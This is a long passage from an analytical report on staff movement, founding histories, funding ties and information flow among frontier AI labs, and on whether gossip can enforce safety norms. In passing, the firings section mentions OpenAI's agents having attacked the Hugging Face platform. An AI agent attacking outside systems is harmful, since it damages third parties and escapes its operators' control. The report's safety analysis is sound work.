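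A company with 711 partners has more than 250,000 pairs of partners, most of which will never exchange staff. Five American labs form only ten pairs, and people have very likely moved between all or nearly all of them. But a map like this one connects two companies after a single move, which isn't enough to create closure among their staff.

### From Meta's recruiting drive to Cat Wu

The press follows a small number of well-known people. The best-known round of moves began in the summer of 2025, when Meta was staffing its new unit, Superintelligence Labs. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Dario Amodei declined to match such offers at Anthropic because he thought matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers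 whom Meta had not approached. Meta also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded.

Axios reports that several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automated tally of press reports, lists 41 direct moves among seven labs between January 2025 and late August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025. The tally is rough, but it fits the other accounts of a burst of hiring that then faded.

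Some researchers went to China. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì* reports that Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, joined TikTok's owner ByteDance in February 2025 to run its main model-building group. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese internet company Tencent in December 2025 and was managing all its work on foundation models by July 2026. These moves create at least a few ties between American and Chinese labs, which otherwise look rather separate.

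In June 2026 two of Google DeepMind's most famous researchers left for rival labs. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design ChatGPT uses, went to OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought him and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

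The next month Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, saying the role was harming her health. Days later she was reported to be returning to OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Another, Barret Zoph, had already returned to OpenAI and left again. In August a group of senior Google researchers, including Jeff Dean, left to start their own company.

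In the autumn Anthropic lost several people who worked on Claude Code, its programming tool and one of its most successful products. Two engineers, Thariq Shihipar and Anthony Morris, announced their departures on 24 October. Cat Wu, who led the product side, left six days later, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026). By the following Wednesday she had announced that she would lead product management for OpenAI's core products. Wu is a product manager, not a researcher, and Zeki's count might not include her because it leaves out managers. She still knows a great deal about how Anthropic builds and sells its tools.

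At the end of November, Chinese media reported that Pang Tianyu had left Tencent less than nine months after joining from a lab in Singapore.

These stories are a poor guide to how common moves are. If a tenth of Zeki's 20,900 people left in a year, there would be about 2,000 departures, but Keenable's tally has only 14 moves for the first eight months of 2026. The stories are more useful for showing how people move. Some return to a former employer. Shazeer had returned to Google before he left it again, and Wu, according to Mint, left Anthropic for the coding start-up Cursor in 2025 and came back shortly afterwards. Others move in groups, as the AlphaFold researchers did.

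Returning to a former lab and moving with colleagues both make it harder to leave a bad record behind. People who may want their old job back have a reason to behave well when they leave, and people who move with colleagues still work with someone who knows how they behaved. Famous researchers can hardly escape their records anyway, but lesser-known engineers, who are far more numerous, have a better chance.

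### Why people leave

Money is the obvious reason for researchers to move between labs. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more to stop people from joining Sutskever's start-up.

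Shares in an unlisted company are especially attractive because their price may jump when it lists. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the appeal of such shares at OpenAI and Anthropic was one reason for the departures in 2026. Google can't offer the same prospect because its shares already trade. Anthropic has now lost this advantage, while OpenAI is expected to list in 2027, according to Parekh.

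A stock market listing can also give existing staff less reason to stay. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must commit to each sale in advance, often 60 days ahead. Some people speculated that Cat Wu had left to sell her shares sooner than colleagues who stayed, but she said this was not a factor.

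Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a staggered timetable that covers both current and former employees, so people don't have to stay at Anthropic to sell shares they already own. People who leave normally lose shares they have not yet earned, which is a stronger reason to stay. Once staff have sold some shares, they can more easily afford to resign, whether over a broken safety promise or for any other reason.

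Researchers told Axios that besides pay, they care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Testing an idea for training large models takes many chips, and only a few companies have enough. This keeps many moves within the frontier labs and makes it more likely that researchers' new colleagues will know their former ones.

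Some people also leave because their lab has changed. In 2025 Google DeepMind began holding back some commercially sensitive papers for six months. Researchers who had joined to do open-ended science ended up working on Gemini, and a former engineer told Nolan that people who thought they had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google".

Safety has drawn some people too. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and complained that his old employer put "shiny products" first. His move is close to what informal enforcement requires, since a lab that neglected a norm lost a valued employee to a rival. It is hard to know how many others left over safety, because a researcher who moves for shares may also prefer the new lab's safety policy. Amodei has reportedly worried that some of Anthropic's newer recruits came for the money rather than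 the mission.

Many researchers also feel that they have little time. According to Axios, some expect AI systems to take over much of the work of improving AI, and worry that their own skills will then be worth less. Researchers who believe this have good reason to take the best offer now, and less reason to care what former colleagues will think of them in ten years. In the terms used earlier, they put a low weight on future losses.

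### What the law allows

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California makes it unusually easy to change jobs. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost all non-competes, which are contract terms that bar departing employees from working for a rival for a set time. One exception is for owners who sell their business. Trade secret law still forbids researchers to take confidential files, but an employer can't stop them from joining a competitor simply because the competitor would benefit.

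According to SignalFire, more than 65% of AI engineers work in the San Francisco and New York areas, so many can change employers without moving house or losing touch with their friends.

In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its legitimate interests. Nolan's 2025 article reports that DeepMind was holding some AI researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months while paying their normal salaries, an arrangement the British call garden leave. It is expensive for the company, and a year away from the work sets a researcher back in a field that changes every few months.

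It is hard to tell how much these restrictions slow people down. DeepMind's two-year retention was nearly as high as Anthropic's, but its ratio of hires to leavers still fell sharply between 2023 and 2026. The career profiles may also be out of date, since someone on garden leave may not list a new employer until the leave ends.

Garden leave also gives word of misconduct time to spread before the offender starts a new job, though its designers probably did not intend this. If a researcher copies files in London and then spends nine months at home, his old team has time to notice and the new lab has time to hear about it. Cat Wu announced her job at OpenAI only five days after leaving Anthropic. Nobody has accused her of anything, but a recruit in California who had done something wrong could start at a new lab before his old team had begun to look.

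## Which labs grew out of which, and what social circles do their staff share?

Labs are tied together by shared history as well as by job moves. The founders of most American frontier labs once worked at Google or OpenAI, and some also have funders, co-authors or relatives in common. The ties are closest among people who work on AI safety, a small minority of the industry's staff.

### Descendants of Google and OpenAI

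Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, follow the careers of the people who built the best-known models. Most of those careers lead back to Google Brain, a research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, came from Google Brain, while Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of Stripe and John Schulman was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley. Dario Amodei moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in 2016, and Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, did the same about two years later.

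People then began to leave OpenAI, Google and Meta to start labs of their own. The table lists the main ones.

| New lab | Year | Founders came from | What the split was mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Safety, and power within OpenAI |
| Inflection AI | 2022 | DeepMind | Building a consumer product |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Control of OpenAI |
| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | Research direction |
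| Reflection AI | 2024 | DeepMind | Probably research direction and money |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI | Safety, and distrust of Altman |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | OpenAI | Independence, after conflict among OpenAI's leaders |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | DeepMind | Probably research direction |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google | Probably research direction and money |
| AMI Labs | 2026 | Meta | Research direction |

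### The quarrels at OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI's co-founders had decided that it needed a for-profit arm to raise enough money. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, quarreled with the others because he wanted to control that arm. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman told a jury that Musk said he wanted control only at first but would not sign a contract saying so. Musk left the board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023.

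Altman had reason to make Musk look bad, since he was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit. But Sutskever, who has also fallen out with Altman, testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", as Fortune (2026) reports. Altman also accuses Musk of trying to poach OpenAI's staff for xAI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). At least one OpenAI engineer, Kyle Kosic, left to co-found xAI and returned a year later.

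Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mostly or entirely over safety. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) counts seven founders, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela. They believed that making models larger would keep improving them and that developers had to build safety in from the start. Fletcher and Khan treat the departure as an ideological break.

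Other accounts also describe a power struggle. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, describes a 2020 meeting that ended in shouting after Altman accused the Amodeis of organising criticism of him to the board. Dario offered to stay if he could report directly to the board and never had to work with Brockman again, but he got neither. To Vima also mentions disputes over credit. Dario says he neither shared Altman's vision nor trusted him, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*.

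These accounts can all be true. Someone who doubts that his chief executive will keep safety promises has good reason to want a direct line to the board. But the mixed motives weaken the departure as a punishment, because anyone at OpenAI who wanted to ignore the safety complaint could call it an office quarrel.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, but he returned within five days. Sutskever had written the board a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever then signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Insiders had tried to punish the head of a frontier lab for his conduct, but gave up once this threatened the lab itself. Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which says it will build a safe superintelligent system before it sells anything.

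Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer and briefly its interim chief executive, also left in 2024, saying she wanted room for her own exploration. In 2026 she testified that Altman had sown chaos and distrust among senior executives, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Her colleagues at Thinking Machines included several people who had led post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Schulman joined them as chief scientist after a few months at Anthropic.

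Barret Zoph went back to OpenAI in January 2026 with Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, two other members of the founding group. Fletcher and Khan suggest that better offers or OpenAI's greater resources may have drawn them back. One of Altman's former colleagues has sued him and another says he doesn't trust Altman, but people lower down still move between the companies. If the model of gossip by Shaw and colleagues is right, the ties lower down matter more than the ties between leaders.

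### Leaving Google and Meta

The founders who left Google seem to have had fewer complaints about safety. Nolan's sources attribute departures from DeepMind to its growing focus on Gemini, its tighter rules on publishing and the money on offer elsewhere. They were describing departures in general, so the motives of particular founders are less certain.

One of those founders is David Silver, a leading figure behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked with him on AlphaGo, had left in 2024 to found Reflection AI with Misha Laskin. Jeff Dean started Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all from Google. The same afternoon, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its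 chairman. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that researchers who started companies were bringing some of their friends.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI to build a personal assistant, but in 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of his staff. Microsoft now competes with DeepMind for researchers in Europe.

Mistral's founders came from DeepMind (Arthur Mensch) and Meta (Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix). Fletcher and Khan describe it as more open with its models and more economical with computing power than the American labs. AMI Labs comes from a deeper disagreement about research. Its founder, Yann LeCun, spent 12 years at Meta and does not believe that ever larger language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

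Safety was a main reason for only two of the ten splits, Anthropic's and Safe Superintelligence's. People who left for other reasons still know many people at their old lab, but they may have no complaints about its conduct to share.

### A shared house, shared funders and shared papers

In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, and he planned to visit the office about once a week. *OpenAI general support* (2017), published by Open Philanthropy, discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. It also lists informal relationships between the two organisations' staff as an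 advantage, because they would help communication.

Open Philanthropy hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety through this partnership. By 2021 the Amodeis had left OpenAI, and the closest of those friendships were now with people at Anthropic. Karnofsky is now married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and went to work there in 2025. He has said publicly that through her he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

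METR, which tests frontier models, began at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Transformer's sources generally think people handle such ties in good faith. But an outsider who sees a funder, an evaluator or an official praise a lab can't easily tell whether friendship played a part.

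Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. Much of the money for training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, comes from the same small circle of donors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

The labs also have financial ties. Axios reports that they invest in one another, buy one another's services and rely on the same cloud providers. Google, for example, is a large investor in Anthropic. The chipmaker Nvidia supplies OpenAI and Anthropic and has invested in Thinking Machines. Such ties can break quickly. Scale AI sold training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind until Meta bought a stake in it in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Those customers then began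 to cut ties with Scale, which now belonged partly to a competitor.

Some academic ties among staff are older than most of the labs. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jan Leike both wrote their doctorates under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In 2017 Leike and Legg, then at DeepMind, published a paper with Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, on training AI systems from human preferences, a method later used to train ChatGPT. By 2025 Amodei was running Anthropic, Leike worked there and Christiano was in government.

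*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students, maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. It links people who wrote a paper together, and the link is weaker when the paper has more authors. The weight is 1/√(n−1) for a paper with n authors, so it is 1 for a two-author paper and about 0.33 for a ten-author paper.

More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network, but this is easy to achieve because even a long chain of co-authors counts as a connection. The position of people who have published under more than one affiliation is more informative. They are under 10% of the authors but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had moved between institutions in mid-career. Their large share of the top quarter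 is partly built into the measure, since anyone who changes employer is likely to gain a second set of co-authors.

Students chose a set of papers by hand, partly from reading lists popular in the AI safety community. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more of these papers than any other institution, yet they rank much lower than elite universities for their connections to other well-connected institutions. Their researchers seem to write mainly with colleagues at their own lab. Direct collaboration between rival labs may therefore be less common than the many friendships suggest, and much of the contact may happen at universities. The students accept that fellowship programmes may make universities look more central than they are.

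Conferences bring together a wider range of people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that 97.1% of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared at machine-learning and language-processing venues. Safety researchers therefore go to the same meetings as people who build the models, including staff of Meta and of Chinese companies. Adam Gleave, who founded the research group FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. If so, meeting one another may be a large part of why they go.

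### The AI safety community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions to understand how the AI safety community keeps itself going. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

The community's ideas draw heavily on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or effort, and on longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues argue that its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting influence on how people discuss AI.

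Shazeda Ahmed described her team's research on the AI safety community in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The team began in 2022 by looking at the Future Fund, a charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried that closed after his company went bankrupt. Many members of the community had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They posted research on web forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work. Ahmed's account is not neutral, since she is a critic who considers much of the fear of human extinction speculative.

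In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) calls the study an ethnography and says it describes close-knit networks that have their own jargon, rely on trust and reputation, and risk becoming a monoculture. Ethnography usually means long observation of people's daily lives, whereas forums, papers and prizes are mostly public, so the study is better evidence of how the community recruits people and spreads ideas than of who trusts whom in private. A companion project, described by Princeton CITP, looks at how people who work on alignment do their jobs.

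Most of the AI safety field works in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, according to Transformer, and some members live with, date and spend their time online with one another. Transformer claims it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in a frontier lab or in their own office. Other factions of San Francisco's AI scene socialise too. The writer Jasmine Sun, interviewed by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, documents the scene by going to every faction's parties.

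Members of the safety community also use reputation to decide whom to let in. Alex Altair, who recently chose applicants for his research team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, admits people only after they have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in the field isn't enough. Membership works on a small scale like the labels in Kandori's model, because strangers can learn something about a person's standing from it. But people earn membership mainly by writing good posts about alignment, which doesn't show whether they or their lab keep promises.

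The community may also punish the wrong things. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of interviews from Berkeley, describes a young researcher who avoids asking stupid questions because he thinks the people around him are elitist. The work draws on fewer than ten formal interviews and about 30 conversations, and the researcher has since softened his view. If he was even partly right, a norm against looking ignorant might discourage a junior evaluator from asking why her lab had shortened a test.

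Critics also worry that members think too much alike. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (trying to explain a model by its internal parts) "misguided", and he blames it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them. Their influence has limits, since Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of this work. Some uniformity helps enforcement, because people who agree on what a proper safety test looks like are more likely to agree that a lab has skipped one, though they may also overlook the same dangers.

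### Who is outside the circle

The 1,815 authors in the co-authorship study would make up less than 9% of the 20,900 researchers and engineers at the ten companies Zeki examined, even if they all worked there. The true share must be smaller, because many of them work at universities.

Most staff of Chinese developers are outside these social circles. Fletcher and Khan's account of staff movements has sections on OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, but none on a Chinese lab. Yao Shunyu's move to Tencent and Wu Yonghui's to ByteDance created a few links to American labs. But Zeki's data show ByteDance and other Asian companies gaining a larger share of recruits in their region, so more researchers there may build a career without ever working for an American lab. Disapproval from people in Berkeley has little effect on a DeepSeek engineer who has no friends there.

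Most staff at xAI and Meta also seem to be outside the safety community. Fletcher and Khan find that people who left OpenAI with an interest in safety mostly went to Anthropic or to new companies. They see no sign at xAI of the systematic safety research found at labs with deeper roots in OpenAI or Google Brain. Meta is harder to place because the researchers it hired in 2025 have former colleagues at every major American lab. But Meta hired them to build models, and knowing people at other labs doesn't mean that they share the safety community's norms.

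Product managers, sales staff and engineers who came from companies such as Apple or Stripe are also mostly outside these social circles, even though they work at the labs. This matters because commercial pressure is the most likely reason to shorten a test, and the people who apply that pressure may never meet anyone who would think less of them for it.

The public is the largest group outside these circles. *Whose Safety?* finds that only about 1% of safety papers study people and 0.8% draw on systems in use. Three leading venues for AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as biased hiring software, published 63 of the 2,182 safety papers. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. According to Transformer, one answered, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with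 me." Sun reports that insiders expect the median person to lose out from AI, yet that person has no part in the conversations through which insiders judge one another. Ellickson's warning that close-knit groups can cooperate at outsiders' expense therefore applies fairly strongly here.

### Close-knit in information, less so in power

Ellickson's definition requires that information circulates easily and that members have broadly equal power over one another. The safety community in the Bay Area and London meets the first condition about as well as a profession could. Its members usually stay in it when they change labs, so their record is more likely to follow them than the record of an engineer who joins OpenAI from Stripe and later leaves for Meta. In terms of the earlier calculation, the chance that others hear about a member's conduct is high and the record fades slowly.

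Power is less equal. Any member can refuse to recommend another or to write a paper with them. But one funder, Coefficient Giving, supports much of the non-profit work, and organisations that test models need the labs to give them access. A small evaluator that criticises Anthropic or Coefficient Giving risks more than either would by criticising the evaluator. The definition therefore fits individual researchers better than the organisations that employ them.

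It fits the industry poorly. OpenAI and DeepMind have many safety researchers who belong to the community, but the executives who set launch dates there mostly don't. Anthropic is the exception, since its chief executive once shared a house with the head of the community's largest funder, who is now his brother-in-law and works for him. Disapproval from old friends should hurt him more than it would Mark Zuckerberg or Musk, if those friends are willing to express it. But Anthropic already has the best grade in the *AI Safety Index*, and the three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, have much weaker ties to the people who might disapprove.

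## What do people in one lab learn about another?

Friends at rival labs share a lot of news, much of it about new models, training methods and what their bosses are like. Evidence that a lab has broken a safety promise seems to get out less often, because the people who have it tend to be the most careful about what they say.

### A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead

The most direct account is Buck Shlegeris's (2026) essay *How useful is the information you get*, written for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Shlegeris estimates that the private information that comes with a job at a frontier lab would be worth as much to him as knowing today everything he will know in about 2.5 months, including rumours. He counts only information that would help him make AI go well.

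This figure is one informed person's guess. The lab employees he asked mostly gave similar figures, but nobody has surveyed them properly, though he would like someone to. He also talks to lab researchers all the time, so someone with fewer friends in the industry would presumably learn more from the job than he would.

The guess covers what employees learn about their own lab. Shlegeris says they have to wait for news of other labs much as outsiders do, and that little information has been widely known across the labs without also being public. But he says some labs track rumours about their competitors well, and that he often gets "great gossip about one AI company" from friends at another. Both statements can be true if a typical story reaches only a few well-connected people at each lab. That would keep q, the chance that a given partner hears of a breach, well below 1.

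If news of a breach always came out 2.5 months late, the delay would hardly matter. In the earlier example of six labs, with a discount factor of 0.8 a year, it would reduce the part of the penalty that the victim doesn't impose by less than 5%. News that never comes out is a much bigger problem, and a single figure for all information doesn't show how much that risk varies by type of news.

### Which news would expose a breach?

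Each of the four safety and secrecy norms depends on different facts, and different people hold them.

| Norm | What outsiders would have to find out | Who knows first |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Whether managers overrode the framework | Safety staff and senior managers |
| Test before release | Which tests the lab ran, and how thoroughly | The evaluation team |
| Report incidents | That a model caused harm or came close to it | Security staff, or the victim |
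| Don't induce recruits to bring secrets | What a recruit brought along | The recruit and the new team |

Labs can detect some of each other's breaches without gossip. Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a lab built and tested a model. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), a simplified six-page card followed three weeks later. Until then, anyone could see that the card was missing. Gossip is useful for breaches that outsiders can't see, such as a test that a lab cut short.

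**Capabilities and release plans.** Labs used to hold new models for a long time before releasing them. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training stage about seven months before release. It kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret from November 2023 or earlier until September 2024, though the press learned the project's name, Q*, in November 2023. Shlegeris thinks that competition now forces labs to release models soon after testing them, so insiders no longer learn about new capabilities much earlier than everyone else. Insiders can also misjudge what they know. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3 model was better than most staff at American labs had expected.

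Knowing a rival's release plans helps a little in enforcing the testing norm. A researcher who hears that a rival will launch in two weeks can ask whether that is enough time for the tests it promised, but the launch date alone doesn't prove that the rival broke the norm.

**Training methods.** Shlegeris says that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, but doesn't say how. These laws are rules for dividing a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. The staff may have heard about them from friends at DeepMind or run similar experiments themselves, so the case isn't clear evidence of gossip.

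By contrast, OpenAI was secretive about the method behind o1, which used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on a model's written-out reasoning. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other labs already knew about it.

A commenter on Shlegeris's essay believes that trade secrets flow much more freely between the labs than from the labs to developers of open models. Such leaks mostly help rivals catch up. They are of little use for enforcing safety norms and matter mainly for the norm against bringing secrets to a new employer. A researcher who hears a rival describe his own team's unpublished method has some reason to suspect that a former colleague took it there, although two teams can easily have the same idea.

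Shlegeris considers safety practice the most important area in which insiders know much more than outsiders. It includes how labs train current models to behave, what goes wrong and how they fix it. His example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that both OpenAI and Anthropic write about this work.

Informal enforcement requires knowing specifically whether a lab did what it promised. Shlegeris's account of his sources is discouraging on this point. The researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. Because they want him to be well informed, they do share a fair amount that is neither widely known nor commercially important. Other researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be leaks of important proprietary information.

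A lab would rarely approve of its staff telling people at other labs that it had shortened a test. The evaluators who know about the test are among the more discreet staff, and those who talk more freely probably know more about training runs than about evaluation schedules. Members of the close-knit safety community seem to use their ties partly to show their employers that they can be trusted.

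**The character of leaders.** Shlegeris would like to know which people at a lab are trustworthy, and how they would respond under pressure to evidence that a model was misaligned (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). He says this is hard for an outsider to judge, though it isn't really secret. Opinions about leaders' character spread easily. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) calls Altman's alleged dishonesty a "rumored trait so widely discussed" that The New Yorker had investigated it.

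Such talk can help a researcher decide where to work. It is less useful for dealing with a particular breach, because someone who knows that a chief executive is sometimes misleading still doesn't know whether he misled people about a model's latest biological weapons tests.

### What keeps news inside

Labs compartmentalize their work, so employees learn only part of what their colleagues are doing. Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outside researcher like him doesn't. That leaves a good deal that even a talkative employee can't pass on. For example, an engineer on a product team may not know that the evaluation team had only four days to run a two-week test.

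Labs also control what their researchers publish. DeepMind embargoes "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to a Financial Times extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), and authors often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the Transformer research for general use today.

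Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models did poorly, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Informal enforcement requires something close to a rival lab's study of OpenAI's flaws, which is better than gossip because others could check it. DeepMind may have feared that OpenAI would publish similar research on Google's models. The embargo became public because staff talked. The newspaper that reported it relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

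Contracts also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign unusually strict agreements (Willison 2024 quotes the main passage). These forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all the shares they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars.

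Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Altman's apology, in which he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that, about a week after the story broke, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

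OpenAI released most, but not all, of its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, and few people confirmed in public that they had been released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the time, compares the problem to secret warrants. Some companies state on their websites that they have never received one, so that they can warn customers by deleting the sentence. Former OpenAI staff had no such signal. Someone who said nothing about the company might have no complaints, might still be bound by the agreement, or might prefer not to get involved. Someone who claimed private knowledge also wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees for similar promises, though apparently without threatening their shares.

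Labs still have ordinary confidentiality rules, and a dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what they forbid. OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (Mowshowitz) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI asked to investigate its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. He says the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang says she was told the reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting.

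Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three fired researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Such work is an official version of the channel between labs, in which people exchange safety information without the commercial details.

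OpenAI denies that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns. It says its investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three researchers describe in their letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It hasn't said what the breach was. Even if OpenAI is right about the facts, the firings may have made its staff more cautious, because they can't tell which disclosure got their colleagues fired. The three say that people at the company are now "afraid to speak".

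### Protected reports and sworn testimony

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, bars AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger and from making contracts that stop them from reporting it, according to the text on FindLaw. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to particular kinds of disaster that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

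According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve breaking the law, and it isn't clear how many people that covers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group. But any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law to the authorities. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so breaking a promise to test can now be a violation.

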